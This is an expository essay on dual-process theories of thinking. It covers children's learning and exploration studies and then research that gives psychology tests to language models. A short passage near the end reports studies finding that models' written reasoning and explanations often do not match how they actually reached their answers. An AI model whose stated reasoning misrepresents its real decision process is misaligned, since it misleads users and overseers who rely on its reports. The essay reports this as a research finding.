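According to *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, adults are slower and less accurate at judging "dust has weight" than "bricks have weight". In the adult version of the lesson experiment, lessons improved their accuracy on the difficult statements, but they were still slower on these than on the easy ones. This is what one would expect if learning science adds a correct answer without removing the intuition, so that people still have to choose the correct answer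 over it.

### Planning at different ages

The two-step task doesn't require factual knowledge. It separates planning from habit because the two lead to opposite choices after an unlikely transition. Decker and colleagues (2016), in *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, gave a version of the task to children, adolescents and adults. All three groups tended to repeat choices that had earned a reward (model-free learning). Children did not use a model of which option leads where to make their choices. Adolescents did, and adults did so more often.

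This is the pattern that the simple prediction calls for, with an early habit system that a late-developing planning system gradually supplements. Later studies make it less neat. Habit doesn't seem to be complete in childhood either, since *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* links its development to changes in the brain's dopamine system during the teenage years. (As Collins and Cockburn noted, model-free choices may not be habits anyway.)

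Planning in the task also needn't be slow or effortful. A memory load normally interferes with adults' planning, but Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) found in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* that the interference disappeared when people had practised the task. Children may therefore do badly partly because the task is less familiar to them.

Children can use what they know about their surroundings if they don't have to plan step by step. In *Children leverage predictive representations for flexible, value-guided choice*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with people aged 7 to 23. When the value of a reward changed, children adjusted their choices. They seemed to use a successor representation, which stores where each choice usually leads but not the steps along the way. For example, a child may know that the left-hand path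 from school leads to the park and the right-hand one to the library. If she hears that there is free ice cream at the library, she can go right without imagining the walk. If builders reroute the paths, though, her stored knowledge is out of date until she learns or works out where they now lead.

This strategy is more flexible than habit and takes less computation than planning, so it doesn't belong clearly to either system. Children may also make bad choices because they plan from a crude representation of their environment, even if the planning itself is perfect. *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (Harhen, 2026) reports that children and adolescents form less detailed representations than adults do.

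### Knowledge, control and understanding the question

A comparison between age groups can't show by itself why the older group does better or worse, because adults know more than children, have more control over their responses, and are better at guessing what an experimenter wants to know.

It is hard to tell why a child fails a conservation task. A five-year-old who says that the longer of two equal rows has more may not understand number, or she may understand it but be unable to suppress "longer means more". She may also be making a sensible guess about what the adult means, because when an adult changes one of the rows and asks the same question again, it usually means that the answer has changed. The question "Are there more daisies or more flowers?" is odd too, and a child could easily hear it as "more daisies than *other* flowers". Houdé and Guichart's version of the conservation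 task avoids the repeated question, because children never see the row being spread out, but its results apply only to children who can already solve the problem.

A memory load reduces adults' control but leaves their knowledge and their understanding of the question intact, so researchers can use one to isolate the effect of control. If children fail a task because they lack control, adults under a load should answer more like children. This prediction is plausible for the brainteasers and the two-step task. On the stereotype problems, however, a load should make adults rely more on the stereotype, so their answers would look less like those of a young child who hasn't learned it.

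## Learning and exploration at different ages

Knowing more can also make it harder to learn something new. On the stereotype and false-memory tasks, older participants made some mistakes because they had knowledge that younger ones lacked. Similarly, preschoolers sometimes work out how an unfamiliar machine operates more readily than university students do, although their working memory and executive function are much weaker. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that this is because childhood favours exploration.

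### The blicket detector

A blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The experimenter secretly operates the box by remote control. Blickets look like any other objects, so people can identify them only by watching what the box does.

Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, used the box to teach two kinds of rule. Under the "or" rule, any one blicket turns the box on, just as either a burglar or the wind can set off an alarm. Under the "and" rule, the box needs two blickets together, just as a microwave must be plugged in and have its button pressed. Adults usually expect the "or" rule.

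The second of their three experiments compared 74 children, most of them aged four or five, with 82 undergraduates. It had three steps:

1. Some participants saw objects A, B and C follow the "and" rule. None of them worked alone, but A and C worked together. Others saw the "or" rule, with A and C each working alone. A third group skipped this step.
2. Everyone then saw three new objects. D did nothing on its own three times, and E did nothing on its own. The box lit up for D and F together, for all three objects, and for D and F again.
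3. The experimenter asked which objects were blickets and which ones to use to turn the box on.

The new evidence fits either rule. Under the "or" rule, F is a blicket and D is not, because D failed on its own. Under the "and" rule, D and F are both blickets, and the evidence doesn't show whether E is one. A person's answer about D shows which rule they have in mind.

| Rule in training | Children who called D a blicket | Adults who called D a blicket |
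|---|---|---|
| "And" | 92% | 25% |
| "Or" | 32% | 11% |

Without training, 42 percent of the children called D a blicket, so they too leaned towards the "or" rule at first. The difference is that they gave it up when the evidence went against it.

The third step tests two other possible explanations, that young children just like saying yes and that adults use the word "blicket" more strictly. After "and" training, 21 of 25 children chose several objects to turn on the box, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. After "or" training, no child chose more than one. D and E had each been on the box for as many successes as failures, yet after "and" training the children chose D more often than E (92 percent against 68), so they weren't just matching objects with lights.

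Adults also had difficulty when the task did not involve a machine. In the third experiment, flowers made a toy bear sneeze, and none of the 27 adults concluded that the flower in D's position was partly responsible.

The children did not use all the evidence equally well. Before the training, the experimenter had shown them that blickets were rare, using a bucket with one blicket and another with four non-blickets. After "and" training, the children were still much more likely than adults to think an object they had never seen on the box was a blicket. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have forgotten the buckets because of their limited working memory.

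### Why the adults did worse

Lucas and colleagues explain the difference with a Bayesian model, in which a learner starts with some expectations and revises them in proportion to how well each possibility predicts the evidence. Suppose the training is 20 times as likely under the "and" rule as under the "or" rule. A learner who first gave the "and" rule a 30 percent chance will now give it 90 percent:

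odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 20 = 8.6, or about 90%

A learner who first gave it 1 percent will reach only 17 percent:

odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 20 = 0.2, or about 17%

Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. These figures are invented, but they show how an adult who has used machines with on-switches all their life could remain unconvinced by a few odd demonstrations.

The actual model covers a range of rules between "and" and "or". If *n* is the number of blickets on the box, then

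probability that the box lights up = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g* × (*n* − *b*)))

where *b* sets how many blickets it takes and *g* sets how reliable the box is. With *g* = 6 and *b* = 0.5, one blicket lights the box 95 percent of the time, which is the "or" rule. With *b* = 1.5, one blicket works only 5 percent of the time and two work 95 percent of the time, which is the "and" rule. The starting expectations that best fitted the adults put *b* at about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the children it was about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so they were open to a much wider range of rules.

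Lucas and colleagues also tested whether children think like adults but answer more randomly. A model with adult expectations and added noise fitted the children's answers much worse (an error of 0.72, against 0.17).

On this account, the children learn better than adults only when the world is unusual. Most switches and alarms work as adults expect, so adults' strong expectations usually let them reach the right answer faster.

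### From age four to adulthood

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, filled in the ages between, with about 30 participants of each new age in each condition. After "and" training, the shares who called D a blicket were:

| Age 4 | Ages 6–7 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12–14 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 56% | 60% | 28% | 25% |

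The decline comes in two drops, one around the start of school and one around puberty. Two drops across five age groups are not strong evidence against the idea that people simply become more set in their views as they gain experience. That process might produce a smoother decline, but school itself provides a lot of experience at once.

A second task is more informative. Participants heard about two characters who either played on a risky toy or refused. If both play on the trampoline and both avoid the diving board, the reason is probably the toys, not the characters' courage. Western adults tend to explain behaviour by personality even when the evidence points to the situation.

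Participants gave two explanations each, so the number that blamed the situation could range from 0 to 2. With no evidence either way, four-year-olds averaged 0.93, adults 0.38, and 12- to 14-year-olds 0.24. The adolescents began with a strong bias towards explaining behaviour by personality, but when the evidence pointed to the situation, they blamed it more often than adults or six-year-olds did. Accumulated knowledge alone can't explain why they shared the adults' bias but were still willing to drop it. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescents are especially interested in new social possibilities.

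The four-year-olds' flexibility on this task is harder to interpret because they blamed the situation almost half the time before they saw any evidence, so they had little bias to overcome.

### Starting hot and cooling down

Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, connects these results to the explore-exploit trade-off in computer science, the choice between trying new options to learn about them and using an option already known to work. For example, someone choosing a restaurant can return to a reliable favourite or try a new place, which may be worse but would give them new information.

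Most solutions to the explore-exploit problem explore first and exploit later, because a beginner has less knowledge to rely on and more time left to use what she learns. Gopnik proposes that human lives follow the same order. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but human children take at least 15 years to do so, even in foraging societies. Adults feed and protect them meanwhile, so children can make mistakes more safely. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* summarises a talk in which Gopnik concludes more broadly that intelligence consists of different kinds of thinking that trade off against one another, with no single all-purpose kind.

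People also explore among ideas. Nobody can consider every possible explanation, so a learner might move from one to another, comparing each new idea with the current one. If she accepts only improvements, she can get stuck on an idea that is better than all its neighbours but worse than a distant alternative. Simulated annealing, a method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal, avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse idea. The search always accepts a better one. It accepts a worse one with probability

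exp(−*d* / *T*)

where *d* is how much worse the new idea is and *T* is the temperature. For a step that is worse by *d* = 1:

- At *T* = 2, the probability is exp(−0.5) = 0.61.
- At *T* = 0.25, it is exp(−4) = 0.02.

In Lucas and colleagues' version, an idea's score is the logarithm of its probability given the evidence, so *d* = 1 means the new idea is about 2.7 times less probable.

The blicket detector shows why this could matter. Suppose a learner thinks that F alone turns on the box, but the better explanation is that D and F do it together. To get there one change at a time, she might first switch to the "and" rule while still believing that F is the only blicket. That hypothesis is worse, because under the "and" rule a single blicket can never turn on the box. If it is worse by 1, a hot searcher will accept it after one or two tries on average, and a cold one after about 55. Both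 would then accept adding D, which is an improvement.

A high-temperature search leaves a right answer as easily as a wrong one, so the temperature has to fall. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that childhood and adolescence may be evolution's way of starting at a high temperature and then lowering it.

Lucas and colleagues say that their results can't show whether children search at a higher temperature or start with weaker expectations. The two explanations have different implications for the adults, however. For the adult above, the "and" rule had a 17 percent chance after the evidence. A search at *T* = 2 visits ideas in proportion to the square root of their probability, which would raise the 17 percent to 31. Higher temperatures would bring it closer to 50 percent but never past it. So if temperature alone explains why 92 percent of the children got the answer, the "and" rule must have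 been the better answer even given what adults expect, and the adults got stuck before reaching it.

### Paying to find out

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, tested whether children explore more than adults when exploring can lose them rewards. Players saw 16 objects, one at a time, that were spotted or striped, with black or white markings. They could put each object on a machine or put it away. On the machine, a good object earned one sticker and a bad one lost two. Players who put an object away lost no stickers but didn't learn whether it was good or bad. In one version, only striped objects with white markings were bad.

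An adult who loses stickers on a white striped object may decide that all white objects lose stickers. She then avoids the white spotted ones too, so she never learns that they earn stickers.

In the third study, 64 children and 45 adults also had to guess whether each of the first four objects was good before they saw the result. The guesses did not differ detectably with age. What differed was whether people tried the objects they expected to be bad:

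| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying an object they expected to be bad | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Share of good objects they tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Average stickers (or stars, for adults) at the end | 8.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The youngest children were the most likely to learn the true rule and earned the least.

In the fourth study, the experimenters chose the objects. Some children and adults saw all four kinds, as children usually do when they choose for themselves, and others saw only three, as adults usually do. Of those who saw all four, 59 percent of the children and 43 percent of the adults gave the correct rule. Of those who saw three, 16 percent of the children and 6 percent of the adults did. The age difference was not statistically significant.

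In the blicket study, children and adults drew different conclusions from the same evidence, whereas here they collected different evidence but drew similar conclusions. Children's advantage therefore seems to have at least one source besides weak expectations.

Liquin and Gopnik conclude that children are willing to give up stickers for information, but one of their results suggests that curiosity doesn't fully explain the children's choices. After the test in the fourth study, the experimenters told everyone the rule and demonstrated it, so there was little left to find out. The children still put 57 percent of the bad objects on the machine, compared with 7 percent for adults. The children may have enjoyed seeing the sad face that appeared, or found it hard to hold back. Their choices alone could be interpreted as weak inhibition as easily as exploration.

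Young children may also explore more because new things capture their attention automatically. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* describes an experiment that separated how new an option looks from how uncertain its value is. Novelty alone was enough to make young children explore more.

### What changes with age

One hypothesis is that children differ from adults mainly in choosing more randomly. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* with 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each player made 25 choices on a grid of 64 tiles. The tiles were worth different numbers of points, but neighbouring tiles had similar values. Players could choose a high-scoring tile again.

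Their model of the choices has three settings. One is how far a player generalises from a tile to its neighbours. The second, β, is how much she values uncertainty:

value of a tile = expected points + β × uncertainty

Suppose a player knows that one tile gives a reward of 30, and expects 25 from an unfamiliar one, with an uncertainty of 10. If β is 0.2, she values the unfamiliar tile at 27 (25 + 0.2 × 10) and prefers the known one, but if β is 0.8, she values it at 33 and prefers to explore. The third setting, temperature, controls how random her choices are. With β at 0.2, she would pick the known tile 95 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 57 percent of the time at 10.

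All three settings changed during childhood and then levelled off. Randomness fell until about age eight and the value placed on uncertainty until about nine, while generalisation rose until about 13. So children choose more randomly than adults, but they are also more inclined to seek out what they don't know, and they infer less from what they have seen.

Giron and colleagues compared this path with computer searches that started from the five- and six-year-olds' settings and looked for better ones. The most successful search, which cooled quickly, followed a similar path to the human age groups until about age 14. None of the searches achieved reliably better scores than adults aged 25 to 55. In this version of the analogy, cooling applies to the adjustment of a person's whole learning strategy. The data come from different people at each age, so we can't tell from them how any one child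 changes.

Five- and six-year-olds tried more new tiles than anyone else, but the best tiles they found were worse than those older players found. Their average score even fell towards the end of a round, when they should have been returning to good tiles. Giron and colleagues call this overexploration, and conclude that people get better at both exploring and exploiting as they grow up.

Other results also limit Gopnik's account. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* notes that younger children search more broadly in some tasks and older children in others, and suggests that task complexity and children's expectations may explain the conflict. The tasks are also very simple. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, which compares people with AI agents, points out that computational studies of human exploration have mostly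 offered only a few possible situations and actions.

Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better than children on laboratory tasks and may explore more widely in some settings. Young children are better than older ones at imagining new uses for a tool but worse than adults at making a new tool, which also requires choosing a good idea and carrying it out.

### Flexible inference with little control

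Gopnik's account of exploration suggests a criticism of dual-process theory, though she doesn't present it as one. In the two-column table, System 2 is controlled and conscious, and it produces answers that are correct by the usual norms. Four-year-olds have poor control, yet they revise an abstract rule in response to evidence roughly as a Bayesian would. If they do this without System 2, sound reasoning can occur without strong control.

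Awareness may also occur without control. In *The Philosophical Baby* (2009), Gopnik compares adult attention to a spotlight and a baby's awareness to a lantern, which lights up everything nearby. On this view, infants are conscious of a great deal but can't focus on one thing at will. The evidence is indirect. Gopnik notes that young children remember things outside the focus of a task better than adults do, but remembering something doesn't prove that they were conscious of it at the time, and babies can't report what they were aware of.

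On the point about reasoning, a dual-process theorist can fairly reply that automatic processes can be sophisticated. Vision, for example, makes complicated inferences without effort. A Bayesian model describes which conclusions people reach, not how they reach them, so its success with four-year-olds is compatible with an automatic process. Evans and Stanovich also deny that good answers have to come from Type 2 processing.

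The defence that Stanovich and colleagues used for stereotypes would also explain the adults' failure. Adults may have learned the "or" rule so well that it comes to mind automatically, and children may do better because they have less to override. But the children also preferred the "or" rule before training, and they abandoned it after a few demonstrations. The defence leaves open whether a Type 1 or a Type 2 process weighed those demonstrations against the preference. If it was Type 1, intuition can do much of what the theory attributes to overriding. If it was Type 2, four-year-olds can do more Type 2 reasoning than their weak executive function would suggest.

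Another reply is that exploring and controlling are separate dimensions. Each kind of thinking can then serve either purpose:

| | Using what one knows | Finding out more |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and automatic | Going back to the usual café | Turning to look at something new |
| Slow and deliberate | Planning a route to the best café | Designing an experiment |

This seems right, though incomplete, and it means that children's exploration doesn't refute the distinction between fast and slow thinking. But their exploration makes the distinction less informative about development, because we could know that a child relies on System 1 without knowing whether she will repeat what worked or try something else.

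The two dimensions may not be fully independent, either. Giron and colleagues cite experiments in which a memory load or time pressure made adults less likely to explore what they were uncertain about. By the usual test, which is whether load or time pressure disrupts a process, that kind of exploration needs System 2. Yet in Giron and colleagues' data it is most common among the youngest children, who have the least working memory. Possibly the children's exploration is a different process, such as an automatic attraction to novelty, that looks the same in the model.

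Gopnik suggests that control instead gets in the way of exploration, and cites a study in which interfering with adults' prefrontal cortex gave them a wider range of ideas. The blicket detector could help to test this. Giving adults a memory load while they answer the questions about D should make them more willing to accept the "and" rule if control makes them inflexible, and less willing if they need control to override the "or" rule. The load would have to start after the demonstrations, since otherwise it might make people forget which objects had lit up the box.

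## Psychologists' tests given to AI models

Deadlines and memory loads can't guarantee that a person isn't deliberating. The experiment looks much cleaner with a language model, because the same model can answer a question twice, once immediately and once after writing a chain of thought. Since 2022, researchers have given models many of the tests that psychologists designed for adults and children, and have often described the results in terms of System 1 and System 2.

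### Reflection tests from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards, and added GPT-4 in a revision the next year. They gave each model 150 problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. They wrote new problems because the originals and their answers were probably in the models' training data. They also tested 500 people online, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

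| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Models older or smaller than these mostly gave nonsensical answers, and when they were right, it was usually by accident. For example, if seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours, four people also need seven hours to tailor four. A model can get this right by repeating the most common number in the question.

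The smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5 percent of the time, while the largest versions of GPT-3 gave it 70 to 90 percent of the time. It disappeared with GPT-4. The initial increase resembles the errors that become more common as children grow up, since a model has to understand the question before the wrong answer can mislead it.

The results were similar for questions with a false assumption, such as where a whale's gills are. Hagendorff and colleagues counted an answer like "on the sides of its head" as a tempting error only if the model correctly answered a separate question about whether whales have gills. GPT-3 made this error on 72 percent of the questions and people on 64 percent, while GPT-4 answered 88 percent correctly.

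### What the written reasoning added

Most of the ChatGPT models' answers to the reflection problems included a chain of thought, and GPT-3's did not. To test how much this mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra. It then wrote out its reasoning every time, and its share of correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent. The share of tempting wrong answers fell further, from 80 to 29 percent, while other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent.

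They also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. GPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 88 percent correct. If GPT-4 were a participant in a two-response experiment, we would say nearly all its correct answers were correct from the start.

Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT models had good intuitions, possibly from seeing many similar problems in training. They gave GPT-3 something like that experience by putting solved problems before each question. With 30 examples, its accuracy on problems like the bat-and-ball one rose from 0 to about 78 percent. People can also acquire the correct intuition through practice, but the examples may have taught GPT-3 a shortcut that works only for this type of problem, subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result.

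GPT-4 scored so high on these problems that later models had almost no room to improve. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the test among dozens of measures, and larger models generally scored as more rational on the benchmark.

Models still get some newer trick questions wrong, and chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *BrainBench* (March 2026) reported that extended reasoning helped with questions about what someone means in a social situation, where the literal reading is wrong. It made answers worse on some other questions, including some about everyday physics, because the model replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

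### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Psychologists know of tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used these to predict where a chain of thought would hurt a model. They expected it to hurt only if the model shared the limitation that makes deliberation bad for people. For three tasks they thought it did:

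- **Artificial grammars.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, then decides whether a new string follows them. People often get a feel for the rules without being able to state them.
- **Faces.** The model sees a face and has to pick the same person from five candidates who all fit the same description. People recognise a face less well after describing it, because words leave out the details that matter.
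- **Vehicles with exceptions.** The model learns which of two labels belongs to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicts the label 80 percent of the time, but each vehicle also has its own colour, so a learner can simply memorise them.

On the grammar task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 64.4 percent when it wrote a chain of thought. Most of the other models also got worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. On a smaller set of these problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent and GPT-4o without a chain of thought scored 94 percent, but differences in their training may explain part of the gap. All six models did worse at recognising faces with a chain of thought, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

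The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning hurt performance. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list to learn every label when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. When it reasoned, it got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score it would get by following the rule that fits 80 percent of the vehicles and ignoring the exceptions.

On three other tasks, Liu and colleagues thought that models didn't share the limitation that affects people. People choose badly among four apartments after seeing dozens of facts for a second each, because they can't remember them all, but a model has all the facts in its input. When one apartment was clearly best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 81 percent of the time without a chain of thought and 95 percent with one. Chain of thought didn't consistently hurt performance on the other two tasks either, and in the final 2025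 version Liu and colleagues call the results on all three mixed. They acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed an effect.

This research uses psychology well, since knowledge about people led to successful predictions about machines. But the predictions came from asking what is hard to express in words and how much the learner can hold in memory. Knowing only that System 2 is slow and careful would not have led to them.

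### Whether the drop persists in newer models

All of Liu and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Later studies used different tasks but found similar drops:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Working out hidden rules in games such as chess and blackjack | On one unusual chess rule, models without reasoning scored 55 to 65%, and reasoning models under 25% |
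| July 2025 | Five tasks built to find where longer reasoning hurts | Accuracy fell on some tasks as reasoning got longer, but stayed high on standard arithmetic |
| October 2026 | Simple operations on letters, such as checking for palindromes | Reasoning hurt Qwen3.6-27B, made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, and could help a model trained to reason |

The first result comes from *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the second from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) and the third from *SyntaxBench* (2026). *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because its tasks were chosen to bring it out. Together, the three papers make it likely that a chain of thought can still lower accuracy. They leave open whether the newest models still get worse at grammars and faces, and developers have since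 released stronger models than any in the table.

### Tests for children

The hidden chess rule resembles the blicket detector because the learner has to accept an unusual rule when the evidence supports it. Most models identified ordinary rules more than 90 percent of the time, and the reasoning models were worse at the unusual ones. This could be loosely compared to how adults held on to the usual rule when four-year-olds gave it up, but no children played these games.

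A better test would be to give a model the blicket task itself. A model trained on adults' writing might favour the "or" rule, and the experimenter could check whether a chain of thought made it more likely to switch rules. The objects would need a new name and story, because blickets may well appear in the model's training data.

Another children's test comes from Piaget. A baby who has found a toy several times in place A will often look there again, even after watching someone hide it in place B. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists a paper on "A-not-B errors" in language models. These errors probably have a different cause than babies' errors. Babies may forget where the toy went, or fail to hold back a reach that worked before. A model can still access the whole text and doesn't have to reach for anything. If it repeats an earlier answer, it may be continuing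 a pattern, as it learned to do in training.

Researchers have also based many tests on false-belief stories, such as the one in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave three sets of these questions to nine models released in 2024 and 2025. HiToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks the ball is?" ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the pairs they compared.

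| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 69 | 78 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 59 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68 | 71 | 78 |

In every pair, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84 percent at the lowest reasoning effort and 69 percent at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions about beliefs.

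Some of the "collapsed" reasoning may simply have been cut off before the model reached an answer. Gong and colleagues limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. An English token is usually four or five characters long, so the limit would fall at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of that length. A cutoff would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48 to 71 percent when they stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

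Their finding about answer options is harder to explain in this way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM when the questions had no answer options. In their chains of thought, the models seemed to look for the best-fitting option instead of working out who believed what.

None of this tests whether models have two ways of tracking beliefs. A better test would look for the signature limit that Apperly and Butterfill predicted. If models with reasoning off could say where a mistaken person thinks an object is but not what she thinks it is, and turning reasoning on fixed only the second failure, there would be a real parallel with their account. An overall rise or fall in accuracy could occur with one system or several.

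### Agents that shop

Language models can now operate a web browser, so researchers can test them with the design tricks that websites use on people. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. In some versions of the shop, one product was selected by default, and in others a label marked one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues classed the default as a Type 1 nudge, which works automatically, and the label as a Type 2 nudge, which works only if the shopper thinks about it.

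| | Chose the favoured product, reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Default | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

As predicted, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the label. These are averages, and the models differed widely. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning lowered the share that kept the default from 84 to 48 percent, the level expected by chance. GPT-5.4-mini went from 91 to 99 percent on the label.

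The weaker default effect is better evidence for the analogy than the stronger label effect, because a person who stops to compare two products should also care less about which one the shop has preselected. The label effect grew by only two points, near the ceiling, and it may not be a bias at all, since a shopper who knows little else about two brands of pasta has good reason to buy the one that other customers liked more.

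Before the experiment, Halimeh and colleagues checked that the reasoning setting was a fair stand-in for the two systems by asking the models to count letters, one of Kahneman's examples of a System 2 activity. Accuracy rose from 80.3 to 99.3 percent with high reasoning. This confirms that reasoning helps models count letters, but counting letters is hard for models partly because they read text in tokens, which usually contain several letters. That has nothing to do with why counting takes people effort. Halimeh and colleagues limit the analogy to behaviour and don't claim that the agents have two systems.

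### Bias and word associations

Many people who reject a stereotype still associate the words that go with it, and dual-process theorists often attribute the association to System 1 and the rejection to System 2. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning reduces such associations in models. A model had to attach one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, to each word in a list about careers and families. Its score was

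share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

so a model that gave Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words would score 0.57, and one with no preference would score about 0. Apsel and Jones averaged the scores over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
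| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the GPT and Claude models, reasoning removed more than two thirds of the bias, but in the other two it removed almost none. (The GPT row compares two different models, so the Claude row is cleaner evidence.)

Apsel and Jones then tried words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any model. If it generally replaced association with careful thought, both kinds of association should have weakened. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings out values that developers trained into the models, which wouldn't cover words like "cause". A dual-process theorist could reply that people who deliberate also suppress only the associations they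 think are wrong. But the chain of thought alone doesn't explain the drop, since Gemini also reasoned and hardly changed.

In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) looked for the two systems in the links between concepts. They built three networks of words for people and for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first network represented System 1 and linked each word to whatever it brought to mind, such as "doctor" to "sick". The other two represented System 2 and linked words to those in their definitions and to related categories. The human System 2 networks had less gender bias than the human System 1 network, but the models showed no consistent difference.

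For the human networks, thousands of volunteers supplied the free associations, but the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database. The low bias in the WordNet networks may reflect how people write dictionaries more than how they think when deliberating. The models had to produce their own definitions, so their networks aren't quite comparable to the WordNet ones.

### From similar answers to similar systems

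Training data is one obstacle to finding two systems in a model's answers. New numbers and objects keep a model from reciting a memorised answer, but a bat-and-ball problem about a potato and a camera is still the same problem. Questionnaires are more vulnerable to this obstacle. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark includes one that asks how much a person relies on reason or on experience, and a model can answer it from what people have written about themselves. De Neys and Raoelison found in 2025 that ChatGPT, like people, rated slow, careful reasoners above quick, intuitive ones. They take this as a sign that the models have absorbed popular beliefs about thinking, which is different from having two ways to think.

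Similar errors can also have different causes. People do much better on the banana-and-bagel version of the bat-and-ball puzzle, because the tempting subtraction takes some effort. Both subtractions may be equally easy for a model. If it makes the mistake just as often on both versions, it isn't making it for the same reason people do, even if its score on the original matches a student's.

A model's chain of thought may not show how it got its answer. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models that had to infer a pattern from examples often gave the right answer after writing down the wrong pattern. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026) reported that Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 gave sources with bogus numbers nearly as much weight as sources with a plausible method, whether reasoning was on or off, so reasoning didn't correct the weakness. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*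 (2026) cites two 2023 studies to show that models' explanations often don't match how they decided. Wason and Evans found the same problem in people with the four-card task.

Turning off a model's reasoning doesn't isolate a System 1, just as giving people a deadline doesn't. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) describes a way to suppress reasoning by inserting a sentence stating that the model has finished thinking. The model could still recover the missing steps, and on harder questions it was meant to do so in a longer answer.

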